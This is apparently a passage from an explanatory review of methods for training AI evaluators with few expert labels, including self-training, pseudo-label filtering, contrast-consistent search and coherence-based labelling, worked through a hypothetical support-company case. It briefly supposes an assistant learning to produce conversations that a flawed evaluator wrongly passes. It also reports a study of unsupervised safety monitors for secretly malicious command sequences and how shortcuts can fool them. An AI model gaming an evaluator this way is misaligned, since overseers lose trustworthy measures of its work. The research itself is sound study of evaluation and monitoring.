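He and colleagues tested this method on reward models that compare two responses to the same prompt. Two were general-purpose models, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2B, which took both responses as input and output "A" or "B". The probability of the chosen letter was the model's confidence. They took about 700,000 comparisons from eight public data sets, kept a sixteenth of the labels for Llama and a quarter for Gemma, hid the rest, and ran three rounds with a confidence threshold of 0.8. A third model, PairRM, was already a reward model, so it received no new labels and was trained only on its own predictions for a different data set.

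The test was RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. The score is the percentage of prompts where the evaluator picks the better response, averaged over four categories, so guessing gives about 50.

| Model and measure | Before self-training | After three rounds | Trained on all labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, average | 68.83 | 84.19 | 86.21 |
| Llama-3-8B, Chat Hard | 40.79 | 59.21 | 65.35 |
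| Gemma-2B, average | 52.44 | 62.54 | 65.76 |
| Gemma-2B, Chat Hard | 35.96 | 35.65 | 37.50 |
| PairRM, average | 58.03 | 70.12 | not tested |
| PairRM, Chat Hard | 53.29 | 42.98 | not tested |

With 43,750 labelled comparisons, self-training closed 88% of the gap between Llama's starting score and its score with all the labels. By the third round, the training set also contained 308,000 pseudo-labels, about seven for every real label. Training on four times as many real labels without pseudo-labels gave a score of 83.72, so in this experiment the pseudo-labels helped about as much as roughly 130,000 additional human labels.

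The Chat Hard category favours simpler responses, according to He and colleagues, while the ordinary Chat category favours longer ones, so an evaluator that relies on length can score better on one and worse on the other. Gemma's Chat Hard score fell from 50.00 before any preference training to 35.96 after training on real labels alone. Self-training barely changed the lower score, and training on all the labels gave 37.50, so pseudo-labels can't explain the fall.

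PairRM is different because it learned only from pseudo-labels after the first measurement. This self-training changed what it measured. Its Safety score rose from 39.80 to 88.91, which accounts for the whole increase in its average, since the other three categories together fell slightly. Its Chat Hard score fell by 10 points, to below chance. We can't tell whether real labels would have caused the same drop, because no version was trained on real labels for the same comparisons.

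He and colleagues also used two versions of the Gemma evaluator, one with self-training and one without, to label training data for a language model. Labels from the self-trained version produced a better language model, at least as judged by GPT-4, which gave it 2.29 out of 10 on the conversation benchmark MT-Bench. With labels from the other version, the score was 1.76.

These results are encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. For Llama and Gemma, the labelled and unlabelled comparisons came from the same mixture of data sets, so the study didn't test what happens when the logs differ from the labelled cases. The smallest labelled set was also more than 200 times the size of the support company's. He et al. acknowledge that an evaluator trained on too few labels may produce poor pseudo-labels, whose errors then spread through later rounds.

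### Labelling single responses

The support company's logs contain single transcripts, not pairs of responses to the same request. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, worked with similar data, but they trained a language model directly instead of a separate evaluator. They had 611 labelled pairs and 20,786 single responses from a public collection of conversations. They based the score $r$ of a response on the average log-probability that the language model assigned to the response's tokens.

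To turn scores into pseudo-labels, the researchers estimated how scores were distributed among the preferred and rejected responses in the labelled pairs. They then looked for the cut-off $\delta$ that minimises the expected share of mistakes,

$$R(\delta) = \pi\,\Pr(r < \delta \mid \text{good}) + (1-\pi)\,\Pr(r > \delta \mid \text{bad}),$$

where $\pi$ is the assumed share of good responses. Training began with all the weight on the labelled pairs and gradually moved it to the pseudo-labelled responses.

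With Mistral-7B, the method reached a win rate of 26.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which GPT-4-Turbo compares answers and the score is corrected for length. The best competing method in the main comparison reached 18.2%. With Llama-3-8B, the new method was about level with an adaptation of He and colleagues' approach. The pseudo-labels seem to have contributed little to Mistral's gain, because it reached 26.5% when the researchers treated every unlabelled response as a good example to imitate, alongside standard preference training. Most of the improvement could have come from training on more conversations rather than from sorting them into good and bad.

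A toy experiment in the same paper also shows how hard it can be to tell where a target comes from. The correct rule was to prefer a short word to a long one. The researchers swapped half of the labels, which left them with no information about the rule on average. With 10 labelled pairs, the method was still right 75.7% of the time, compared with at most 59.4% for competing methods. This accuracy must have come from something other than those labels, such as the starting model, the unlabelled cases or the choice of training settings. Lee and colleagues take the result as evidence of robustness to noise, but the same tendency to prefer short words would have been a mistake if people had preferred long ones.

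Evaluators trained on comparisons are also hard to use on single responses, because Bradley-Terry scores have no natural threshold between good and bad. Suppose the good and bad responses to one prompt score 101 and 100, while those to another score 1 and 0. The evaluator ranks both pairs correctly, but any cut-off between 1 and 100 would label both responses to the first prompt good and both responses to the second bad.

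Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PerSPL*, addressed this when they trained reward models for individual users. They added a small penalty on the squared average of the two scores in each labelled pair,

$$\left(\frac{r^+ + r^-}{2}\right)^2,$$

where $r^+$ is the score of the preferred response and $r^-$ that of the rejected one. This pulls each pair towards being centred on zero. In the example, both pairs would ideally become 0.5 and −0.5, and a cut-off at zero would label all four responses correctly.

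The researchers tested the penalty on ratings of chatbot answers with simulated users and on preferences between summaries with real users. For users whose labels had been part of the main training, adding pseudo-labels cut accuracy by 2.9 to 6.5 percentage points without the penalty and raised it by 0.5 to 1.8 points with it. The penalty made almost no difference when the researchers trained on labels alone. An evaluator without centred scores can therefore look as good on labelled pairs as one with them, but produce much worse pseudo-labels. The support company can avoid this particular problem because its experts gave yes-or-no verdicts.

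### Ten thousand wrong pseudo-labels

Suppose the company's threshold keeps 100,000 transcripts and 90% of their pseudo-labels are correct. The training set then contains 10,000 wrong pseudo-labels and only 200 expert labels. The damage from these errors depends on where they occur.

Suppose 70,000 of the kept transcripts are solved and 30,000 are unsolved, and 40% of each group are long. In one case, the evaluator makes errors at random. In the other, all 10,000 errors are long, unsolved transcripts that the evaluator marked as solved.

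| Transcripts | Number kept | Marked "solved" with random errors | Marked "solved" with errors favouring length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and solved | 28,000 | 90% | 100% |
| Short and solved | 42,000 | 90% | 100% |
| Long and unsolved | 12,000 | 10% | 83% |
| Short and unsolved | 18,000 | 10% | 0% |

Suppose the next evaluator can tell these four groups apart and learns the share of each group that is marked as solved. If the labelling errors are random, it gives solved conversations a 90% chance of being solved and unsolved ones a 10% chance. At a threshold of 0.5, every verdict is right even though a tenth of the training labels were wrong. A large network might still memorise some of the errors, but it won't learn a false rule from them.

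When the first evaluator's errors favour length, the next evaluator passes every long, unsolved conversation, including the 2,000 that the first had labelled correctly. It now makes 12,000 mistakes instead of 10,000. About 24 of the 200 expert labels would concern long, unsolved conversations, but if every label counts equally, they reduce the share of wrong labels for these conversations only from 83.3% to 83.2%. To reduce that share to 50%, each expert label would have to count as much as 333 pseudo-labels. Giving the two sources equal total weight would be enough, since each expert label would then count as much as 500 pseudo-labels and the share would fall to 42%.

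More logs would not solve the problem. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LEASE*, derived a bound on the expected loss of a reward model trained on $N_l$ labelled and $N_u$ pseudo-labelled cases. Apart from the training loss and a term for the model's flexibility, it contains

$$\eta\,\Omega + 3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2(N_l+N_u)}},$$

where $\eta$ is the pseudo-labels' error rate, $\Omega$ is the largest possible loss on one case and $1-\delta$ is the probability with which the bound holds. At 95% probability, adding 100,000 logs to 200 labels cuts the second term from 0.29 to 0.01. But if 10% of the pseudo-labels are wrong and the largest loss is 3, the first term adds 0.3, which cancels the benefit. The bound covers the worst case, so it makes no distinction between random errors and errors that all favour length.

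### Confirmation bias

Researchers use the term confirmation bias for the effect in which wrong pseudo-labels reinforce the mistakes that produced them. In the example with long conversations, the second evaluator gives all 12,000 long, unsolved transcripts an 83% chance of being solved, so they all pass the threshold of 0.8. After another round of training, that probability rises above 99%, but the accuracy of the pseudo-labels has fallen from 90% to 88%. The company might mistake the evaluator's growing confidence for progress.

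Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, observed a similar process in language models trained to solve maths problems, rather than in evaluators. A model attempted each problem several times, and its most common answer became the pseudo-label. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the attempts that matched it. Other unsupervised methods also use agreement, by searching for labels that are coherent across cases.

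The models improved at first and then got sharply worse. The pseudo-labels had been getting less accurate before the collapse. To find the cause, the researchers ran a version that used the true answers to exclude wrong pseudo-labels from training. Performance then remained stable, which is good evidence that the wrong labels were the main cause.

An evaluator trained on a fixed archive has one advantage over these models because its errors don't change the transcripts. That advantage disappears if the company also uses the evaluator to train its assistant. The assistant could learn to write the long conversations that the evaluator wrongly passes, and those would enter the next batch of logs.

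### Raising the threshold and adding ensembles

Liu and colleagues tested thresholds on simulated robots, using only 100 labelled comparisons. They trained three reward models and kept a pseudo-label only if the average prediction was confident and the three models gave similar probabilities. On three tasks with a simulated robot hand, the average accuracy of the pseudo-labels was:

| Filter | Accuracy of pseudo-labels |
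|---|---|
| None | 85.4% |
| Confidence only | 86.0% |
| Agreement among models only | 85.1% |
| Both | 87.4% |

Filtering by confidence alone made almost no difference, and the two filters together cut the error rate by only about a seventh. The paper's text reports improvements of up to 6.9% on these tasks, but its table doesn't support a gain that large. Filtering was still worthwhile, because a reward model trained on unfiltered pseudo-labels predicted the true reward less accurately than one trained on the 100 labels alone.

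If the support company achieved the same reduction, it would still have about 8,600 wrong pseudo-labels. An ensemble is most useful when its members make different mistakes. Three evaluators that start from the same pretrained model and learn from the same 200 labels might all score longer responses too highly, and their agreement would then make the wrong labels look more reliable.

A stricter threshold also removes more of the difficult cases. To recover some of them in image classification, Jiang and colleagues trained a second network to propose better labels for discarded images and select the images likely to be useful. Adding this network to five existing methods reduced the error rate by 1.49 percentage points on average. Reusing the selected images with their original pseudo-labels gave worse results than leaving them out.

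The second network learned from whether its corrections improved predictions on a set of trusted cases, which included the labelled images and unlabelled images with confident pseudo-labels. If the evaluator is confidently wrong about long conversations, such a check could reward corrections that make the same mistake.

### Recalibrating on labelled cases

Recalibration uses expert labels to adjust the evaluator's probabilities. Xu and colleagues did this separately for each user. They fitted a curve that converts a response's score into the estimated chance that the user would prefer it, constrained so that a higher score never lowers that chance. A response received a pseudo-label only if this estimate was far enough from 50%. They refitted the curve during training and replaced all the pseudo-labels at the end of each round.

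For the support company, a single recalibration curve for all transcripts would not be enough. In the example with errors favouring length, the first evaluator marks 80,000 transcripts as solved, of which 70,000 really are. Recalibration would correctly reduce its confidence in these verdicts to about 88% on average. If the verdicts all had similar scores, they would still pass a threshold of 0.8, and all 10,000 errors would remain.

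Calibrating long and short conversations separately would reveal the problem. The first evaluator marks 38,000 long conversations as solved, but only 74% of these verdicts are right, so the threshold would exclude them. The only long conversations left would then be the 2,000 marked as unsolved, and the next evaluator could learn that long conversations are bad. It would be safer to drop the pseudo-labels for all long conversations and rely on the roughly 80 expert labels for that group.

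To make this correction, the company must first suspect length, and it must calibrate on expert labels that the evaluator did not learn from.

Recalibration on labelled cases is less reliable when the unlabelled logs differ from those cases. Xu and colleagues tested this by changing which language models had written the unlabelled responses. They had also swapped 20% of the preference labels to make the task harder. When the labelled and unlabelled responses came from the same six models, pseudo-labels raised accuracy by 3.21 percentage points. When all the unlabelled responses came from two other models, the gain was only 0.66 points. Updating a support assistant could cause a similar mismatch between old expert labels and new logs.

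### Restarting from fresh weights

Both reward-modelling studies restarted training each round instead of continuing from the previous round's weights. He and colleagues returned to the original language model because they expected repeated training on the same data to cause overfitting. In PerSPL, the reward model was a small layer on top of a frozen language model, and the researchers reset this layer to random values each round. Neither study compared the two approaches, so they don't show how much restarting helped.

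Restarting can remove learned patterns stored in the weights, but it leaves the pseudo-labels unchanged. In the example, a fresh evaluator would still train on 12,000 long, unsolved conversations, 83% of which are marked as solved. It would learn the same rule as one that continued from the previous round.

### Buying labels where errors cost most

The company could also ask experts to check some of the pseudo-labels. Wang and colleagues propose choosing cases by how much a wrong pseudo-label changes the training signal. In their reinforcement learning method, this signal is the advantage of each attempt, which measures how its reward compares with the rewards of other attempts at the same problem:

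$$A_g = \frac{r_g - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

The "corrective advantage gap" is the distance $\lVert A - \tilde{A} \rVert_2$ between $A$, the advantages under the true answer, and $\tilde{A}$, the advantages under the pseudo-label.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem, of which five give the same wrong answer and three give the right one. Under the true answer, the right attempts have an advantage of 1.29 and the wrong ones −0.77. Using the majority's answer reverses these signs, so training pushes the model in exactly the wrong direction, and the gap between the two sets of advantages is 5.66. If none of the eight attempts is right, the true answer gives them all the same reward, so the model learns nothing from it. Training on the majority's answer still pushes the model toward a wrong answer, but the gap is only 2.83. An expert's answer is therefore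 more valuable for the first problem, which the model already solves some of the time.

Nobody can calculate this gap before buying the true answer. The researchers therefore trained two small classifiers on the answers bought so far. The first estimated which pseudo-labels were reliable, and the second predicted the gap for the others. The method kept the most reliable pseudo-labels, bought true answers where the predicted gap was largest, and dropped the remaining problems. With an 8-billion-parameter model and a budget for 20% of the answers, the average scores on six maths benchmarks were:

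| Training labels | Average score |
|---|---|
| Pseudo-labels only | 36.52 |
| 20% true answers chosen at random, pseudo-labels for the rest | 35.46 |
| 20% true answers with the largest actual gap, pseudo-labels for the rest | 39.51 |
| 20% true answers with the largest predicted gap, doubtful pseudo-labels dropped | 43.59 |
| True answers only | 44.59 |

Getting expert labels for randomly chosen examples didn't help while the other wrong pseudo-labels remained in the training set. The full method even beat selection by the actual gap, probably because it also dropped doubtful pseudo-labels. In a separate test, random selection and the other simple selection rules worked better when the researchers trained only on the expert labels, without pseudo-labels.

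The support company can't afford labels on this scale, because labelling 20% of its 100,000 kept transcripts at 5 dollars each would cost 100,000 dollars. With 500 dollars, it could have experts check 100 more transcripts. About 10 of their pseudo-labels would be wrong if the company chose the transcripts at random, and about 26 if it chose them from the long conversations marked as solved. Correcting 26 of 100,000 pseudo-labels would change little. The corrections would mainly help the company decide which group of pseudo-labels to drop, or estimate the average error so that it can correct for it statistically.

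## When the most prominent pattern is not what the experts judged

Self-training begins with the experts' verdicts and extends them to the logs. The company could instead search the 200,000 transcripts for a division into two classes first, then use a few expert labels to decide which class means "solved". This search relies on a form of the cluster assumption. A pretrained language model has probably learned a good deal about what solving a problem involves, and the search might recover this knowledge without copying the labellers' mistakes. But the transcripts also divide by courtesy, topic and length, and an unlabelled search does not favour the experts' division over these.

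### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe without labels. For the support company, it would turn each transcript into two texts. Both would ask whether the assistant solved the problem, but one, $x^+$, would end with "Yes" and the other, $x^-$, with "No". A language model reads both texts, and the probe converts its activations into $p(x^+)$ and $p(x^-)$, the probabilities that each answer is true. Exactly one of the answers is true, so the two probabilities should add up to 1 and one of them should be close to 0. The loss over $n$ transcripts is

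$$L_{\text{CCS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\big[p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2\Big).$$

If the probe gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.2, the first term is 0.01 and the second is 0.04. If it gives both answers 0.5, the first term is 0 but the second is 0.25.

The most obvious difference between the two texts is their last word. To remove this difference, the method subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text's activation, and does the same for the "No" texts. The loss stays the same if every "Yes" and "No" swap places, so it can't determine which class is true. Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy. The company could easily choose between the two assignments with its 200 expert labels.

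CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five language models and ten data sets, which included film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. Each data set had equal numbers of each answer. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. When the prompt contained wrong answers to earlier questions, one model's accuracy when asked directly fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on that model stayed above 82%.

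Burns and colleagues concluded that truth is often a salient feature, meaning that the model's activations vary strongly with it, so even a crude search finds it. Principal component analysis (PCA) is one such search. It takes the direction along which the contrast pairs differ most, without using the CCS loss, and was 70.1% accurate, almost as good as CCS.

### Why courtesy can satisfy the loss

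A probe that answers "Yes" with certainty for every transcript that ends politely, and "No" with certainty for all the others, has a CCS loss of zero, because its probabilities always add up to 1 and it is never uncertain. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that a probe can reach zero loss in this way for any yes-or-no feature of the cases. If $h(x)$ is 1 when the feature is present and 0 otherwise, setting $p(x^+) = h(x)$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h(x)$ makes both terms of the loss zero. They also proved that, under a symmetrical version of the loss, for any probe and any other way of dividing the cases, there is a probe that divides them that way and has the same loss.

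A simple linear probe may be unable to express most of these divisions, and training may never find them. The theorems therefore don't determine which feature CCS will learn, which depends on salience. In a toy model, suppose correctness shifts the difference between a transcript's two texts by $\pm\tau$ in one direction, and courtesy shifts it by $\pm\kappa$ in a perpendicular direction. If the two features are independent and each splits the logs evenly, the variances in these directions are $\tau^2$ and $\kappa^2$. PCA's first component then captures courtesy whenever $\kappa$ is larger than $\tau$, and adding more logs only makes this outcome more certain.

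Levinstein and Herrmann had already found that CCS sometimes learns features unrelated to truth. Farquhar and colleagues gave the first controlled demonstration of which features it can learn instead, by adding either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews. The accuracy of CCS, PCA and a clustering method at telling positive from negative reviews fell to chance (50%). PCA and the clustering method detected the added word instead, as did many of the CCS probes. Some CCS probes detected it perfectly and others did not, although they differed only in their random starting values.

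In a second experiment with a more realistic cue, the prompt described Alice as an expert and gave her opinion of the review, chosen at random as positive or negative. All three methods then predicted Alice's opinion and largely ignored the review. A model trained to follow instructions showed an equally clear effect only when the prompt repeated her opinion. The probes might simply have detected whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt, but either way they had not learned to judge the review.

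The result changed even without a planted cue. On questions about common misconceptions, adding an instruction to interpret each question literally made the methods more accurate with one of the models. The instruction did not change which answers were true, so a method that had found the model's knowledge should have been less sensitive to it.

Stricter consistency rules might exclude "Banana", but Farquhar and colleagues doubt they would exclude other people's opinions. A language model needs to represent such opinions to predict text, and they can be as logically consistent as knowledge. In the support case, the customer's belief that the problem is solved satisfies the same consistency rules as the fact that it is solved, so only cases where the customer is wrong could distinguish the two.

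Changing the normalisation is another possible remedy. In *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) point out that after normalisation removes the difference between "Yes" and "No", the next most salient feature may not be knowledge. They propose grouping similar contrast pairs and normalising each group separately. In a later test with a misleading opinion in the prompt, this method made no appreciable difference.

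### Internal coherence maximisation

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, searched for labels instead of a direction in the activations. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), looks for a set of labels in which a pretrained model can predict each label from all the others. For a labelled set $D$, the score is

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_{i}\log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big) \;-\; I(D).$$

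The sum measures how well the model predicts each label $y_i$ from the other labelled cases. $I(D)$ counts logical contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to a maths problem as both correct, or labelling response A better than response B and B better than A. The researchers set $\alpha$ between 20 and 50.

Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM searches step by step:

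1. Give random labels to a few cases, usually eight.
2. Pick another case, which may already have a label, and give it the label that the model finds most likely in light of the rest.
3. Resolve any contradictions by trying the consistent combinations of labels and keeping the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if it raises $U$. If it lowers $U$ by an amount $d$, keep it with probability $e^{-d/T}$.

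The "temperature" $T$ starts at 10 and falls as the search proceeds. A change that lowers the score by 5 points has a 61% chance of being kept at the first step but only about 2% at the thousandth. The search can therefore recover from bad early labels, and even starting with eight wrong labels reduced accuracy only moderately.

The researchers then fine-tuned Llama models on the labels ICM had produced. The models had to check maths solutions (GSM8K), recognise common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and choose the more helpful and harmless response (Alpaca). The table compares their accuracy with that of models trained on reference labels, which were the correct answers for GSM8K and TruthfulQA and one person's judgement per case for Alpaca.

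| Task | CCS | Labels from GPT-4o | ICM | Reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.0% | 75.1% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Alpaca | 53.0% | 65.2% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

Training on ICM's labels came within about a point of training on correct answers and did better than training on individual human judgements. ICM's labels also worked better than equally accurate labels with randomly placed errors. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's understanding of the task better. That helps when the model's understanding is close to the experts', as it seems to have been here.

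A larger experiment compared options like the support company's, a few human labels or many unlabelled cases. Reward models trained on 5,000 ICM-labelled comparisons outperformed those trained on 512 human labels, by 15.2% with Claude 3.5 Haiku and 6% with Claude 4 Sonnet. However, 5,000 human labels produced a better Sonnet reward model than ICM did. On the two hardest test sets, most of the reward models were close to chance, but the Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels was 66% accurate. The additional human labels therefore provided information that the search could not extract from the pretrained model.

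### When the model doesn't share the experts' concept

Wen and colleagues also designed a task on which ICM should fail. They imagined a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and built pairs in which exactly one poem mentioned it. They asked the model only which poem was better. ICM did no better than random guessing, because the model doesn't rate poems by whether they mention the sun.

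The support company's rule on handovers is similar because it is company policy, and pretraining would not particularly lead a model to divide the transcripts that way. Writing the rule in the prompt could help, but the company would still need expert labels to check whether the model applied it as intended.

Wen and colleagues present mutual predictability as an answer to the problem that Farquhar and colleagues found with logical consistency. It excludes arbitrary labels, but labels based on courtesy are also easy to predict. Suppose ICM compares two ways to label 100 transcripts. The model assigns a probability of 95% to each courtesy-based label but only 80% to each expert verdict, because judging a repair requires product knowledge. The log-probabilities sum to −5.1 for the courtesy-based labels and −22.3 for the expert verdicts. If neither set contains contradictions, ICM gives the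 courtesy-based labels the higher score.

Marking every transcript as "solved" might score higher still. On Alpaca, a consistency check prevented such solutions, and ICM almost always gave every case the same label when the researchers removed it. The company's transcripts mostly concern different problems, so few pairs of verdicts could contradict each other.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory in which methods like ICM favour behaviour with a short description, and presents a proof that coherence is the optimal way to regularise semi-supervised learning. But a short description doesn't guarantee the right target, since "ended politely" may be a much shorter rule than the experts' definition of a solved problem.

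### Tests with competing features

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argued that the usual benchmarks make these methods look more reliable than they are. In many of these benchmarks, no feature is more salient than truth, the training set is balanced, and every question has an answer. The researchers built data sets without these advantages and tested CCS, PCA, several prompting methods and probes trained on an easier task. They did not test ICM, but they included a prompting method that needs less computation and had produced similarly accurate labels in earlier work.

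In one set of tests, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters had to identify the correct one of two solutions to a maths problem. The researchers added one of three cues, each favouring a randomly chosen solution:

| Added cue | Usual change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| A professor agrees with the solution's answer | Drop of more than 10 points |
| The solution has extra or unusual punctuation | Within 5 points |
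| The solution is in the past or future tense | Within 2 points |

The professor's opinion is a sycophancy cue: it can lead the model to agree with someone instead of judging the solution. Canavan and colleagues suggest that it did the most damage because it was the most salient of the three cues. But they inferred its salience largely from the damage, so the experiment gives no independent way to predict which cue in a new archive will be damaging.

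The researchers also used data with two real features. LIAR contains political statements labelled separately for factual correctness and political leaning, and the two sets of labels were uncorrelated. Every method tracked political leaning when the researchers asked about it in the prompt, but when they asked about factual correctness, every method except the ensembles of PCA probes still tracked political leaning more closely. When they asked which news comments were sexually explicit, all but one of the methods tracked toxicity at least about as well as explicitness.

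Asking the right question in the prompt was therefore not enough to determine what the evaluator measured. The support company could write "Did the assistant correctly solve the problem?" in its prompt, and a search could still divide the transcripts by the customer's mood.

### Rare failures in mostly good logs

A safety monitor often has to find a few failures among thousands of acceptable cases. The toy model shows why this is hard for an unsupervised search. If a share $\pi$ of the cases is good, the variance that correctness causes is no longer $\tau^2$ but

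$$4\pi(1-\pi)\,\tau^2.$$

With 70% good cases, as in the support archive, this variance is still $0.84\,\tau^2$. With 99% it is about $0.04\,\tau^2$, so a competing feature that splits the logs evenly has a larger variance even if its effect on the activations is only slightly more than a fifth as strong. When every case is good, "Yes" is always the true answer, so subtracting the averages removes the difference between true and false along with the difference between "Yes" and "No".

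Canavan and colleagues tested this on sequences of ten computer commands. Some were honest attempts at a task, while others secretly downloaded and ran a harmless stand-in for malware. They varied the share of safe sequences in the training data and used AUC to measure how well each method ranked safe sequences above malicious ones. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, the only method to exceed 0.75 was a probe trained solely on a separate, easy set of labelled statements. It reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter model, although CCS could reach 0.75 with the smaller model when the training data were balanced.

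The method that did not use the command logs performed best. But this result depended heavily on model size, so it doesn't show that labels from an easy task are generally enough.

The data also contained a possible shortcut. A weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones. An evaluator that detected only the weaker model's commands would have an AUROC of about 0.79. Canavan and colleagues report these percentages, but they don't show whether any probe used the difference. Even the score of 0.87 is therefore uncertain evidence that a probe recognised malicious behaviour.

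The results with maths solutions fit the toy model only partly. CCS and PCA did much worse when all the training solutions were correct, as the formula predicts. The formula also predicts worse results when all the solutions were wrong, but in that case both methods did as well as with balanced data or better. An unbalanced archive is therefore a warning sign, but its effect is hard to predict without labelled cases.

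Randomly chosen expert labels help little here. If 1% of cases are failures, a sample of 200 contains only about two. The company could use a rough classifier to balance the logs before searching them, but if that classifier follows a competing feature, the new sample will contain more cases with that feature, whether or not they are failures.

### Confidence without an answer

Some cases have no single correct verdict, such as the temporary workarounds on which the company's experts disagree. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political opinions that nobody could objectively mark as right or wrong. A good method would give the maths solutions very high or very low scores and the opinions intermediate ones. To measure this, the researchers compared the variance of the maths scores, $V_G$, with that of the political scores, $V_P$:

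$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac12 V_G}{\tfrac12 V_G + \tfrac12 V_P + \tfrac14(\mu_G-\mu_P)^2},$$

where $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$ are the average scores. The measure approaches 1 if all the opinions get the same score, in the middle of the maths scores. It is 0.5 if the two sets of scores look identical.

Every method that used no labels from the mixed data set stayed below 0.6, including some that ranked the maths solutions well. If the political and maths scores have the same average, 0.6 means the political scores are still about four-fifths as spread out as the maths scores. CCS failed in a different way, by separating the maths problems from the political statements. Filtering such an evaluator's pseudo-labels by confidence would not reliably remove cases that have no correct answer.

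### Adding labels from an easier task

Canavan and colleagues hoped that a few labels could steer the search away from competing features. Their hybrid method trains a probe on a weighted sum of two losses,

$$L = L_{\text{CCS}}(\text{unlabelled hard cases}) + \lambda\, L_{\text{labels}}(\text{labelled easy cases}).$$

The easy cases were statements about which of two numbers is larger. The unsupervised loss was meant to find prominent features in the hard task, and the labels were meant to rule out features unrelated to truth.

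The researchers also combined up to 256 probes into ensembles. In one version, each new probe got a positive or negative weight depending on whether it mostly agreed with the ensemble so far. In another, probes that did better on the easy task got more weight. The hybrid method and the ensembles sometimes beat the existing methods, but neither was reliable across the tests.

A likely reason is that the competing features were absent from the easy examples. The statements about numbers don't include a professor's opinion, so the loss on the easy labels can reward a probe for recognising truth but can't penalise it for following the professor on the maths problems.

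The support company is in a better position because its 200 labels come from a random sample of the same logs and cover the 12 transcripts in which judging by courtesy gives the wrong verdict. So the hybrid method's failure doesn't show that the company's labels would fail too, provided they are given enough weight in training.

### How many labels would rule out a competing feature

Expert labels can distinguish two evaluators only on logs where the evaluators disagree. Suppose one evaluator scores logs by their courtesy, the other mostly recognises correct solutions, and they disagree on 6% of logs. If the experts side with the better evaluator in 80% of these disagreements, then across eleven disagreements the majority of labels would favour the better evaluator about 99% of the time. Finding eleven disagreements would take around 183 expert labels if the logs were chosen at random, but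 only 11 if the experts labelled only disagreements.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, measured this kind of saving on images. Their method, DivDis, trains one network with several outputs, called heads, each of which acts as a separate classifier. Every head has to fit the labelled cases, but the heads also have to make statistically independent predictions on the unlabelled ones:

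$$\sum_i L_{\text{labels}}(f_i) + \lambda\sum_{i\neq j} \mathrm{MI}\big(f_i(\tilde{x}),\, f_j(\tilde{x})\big).$$

Here $f_i$ is a head and MI is mutual information, which is zero when two heads' predictions are independent. Rewarding disagreement alone would not work, because a classifier and its exact opposite disagree on every case while using the same feature. After training, people label the cases where the heads disagree most, and the developer keeps the most accurate head.

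In the hardest tests, the competing feature matched the label in every training case. For example, all the waterbirds appeared in front of water and all the landbirds in front of land. The unlabelled images also included waterbirds in front of land and landbirds in front of water. With 4 labels from these new images, DivDis did better than two fine-tuning methods did with 128 labels. Choosing which images to label at random took more labels than choosing those on which DivDis's predictions disagreed, but still fewer than the other methods needed. On another set of images, DivDis needed only one well-chosen label.

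These numbers cover only the final choice between heads, after the network had learned from a labelled training set. The tests also had a known competing feature and usually two heads. If neither head tracks the right quality, more labels will only help choose the better of two bad classifiers. Even with a suitable pair of features, the method doesn't always work well. On the standard version of a face data set, its accuracy for the worst-served group was 55%, while a competing method reached 81% when its developers could tune it on that group.

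In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) found that 256 or 1,024 correct labels on a broad set of exam questions brought out most of the knowledge in a 70-billion-parameter language model, but did not reliably do so for an 8-billion-parameter one. They also mixed correct labels with less accurate ones from a small model, assuming the less accurate labels cost a tenth as much. With a budget for about 257 correct labels, the best mixture was 90% cheap labels, and the training used the correct ones last. With sixteen times that budget, buying only correct labels was best.

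Adding two examples to each prompt improved accuracy by up to 5 points for the same budget. It hardly mattered whether the examples had correct labels, so Mallen and Belrose suggest that the examples helped by making the task more salient. The support company could easily try this. However, the experiment had no planted competing feature, so its label counts show how quickly a model learns a task, not how many labels would stop it from following courtesy.

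Neither study provides a number that the company can apply to its transcripts. The company could still borrow the approach of Lee and colleagues by training two evaluators that fit the 200 labels but differ as much as possible on the logs, then asking experts to label some of the disagreements. This could find polite failures that two ordinary evaluators would both miss. If the experts' labels show that the evaluators differ mainly by topic, the company will have to train another pair.

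## Reading judgements out of user reactions

Many of the company's transcripts already contain signs of whether the customer was satisfied. The customer says thank you, complains, asks the same question again or leaves without a word. Researchers call these signs implicit feedback, while a thumbs-up is explicit feedback. A developer can turn implicit feedback into training labels without paying an expert, but those labels reflect the customer's judgement, and the evaluator is supposed to reproduce the judgement of experts.

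### From a few ratings to a rubric

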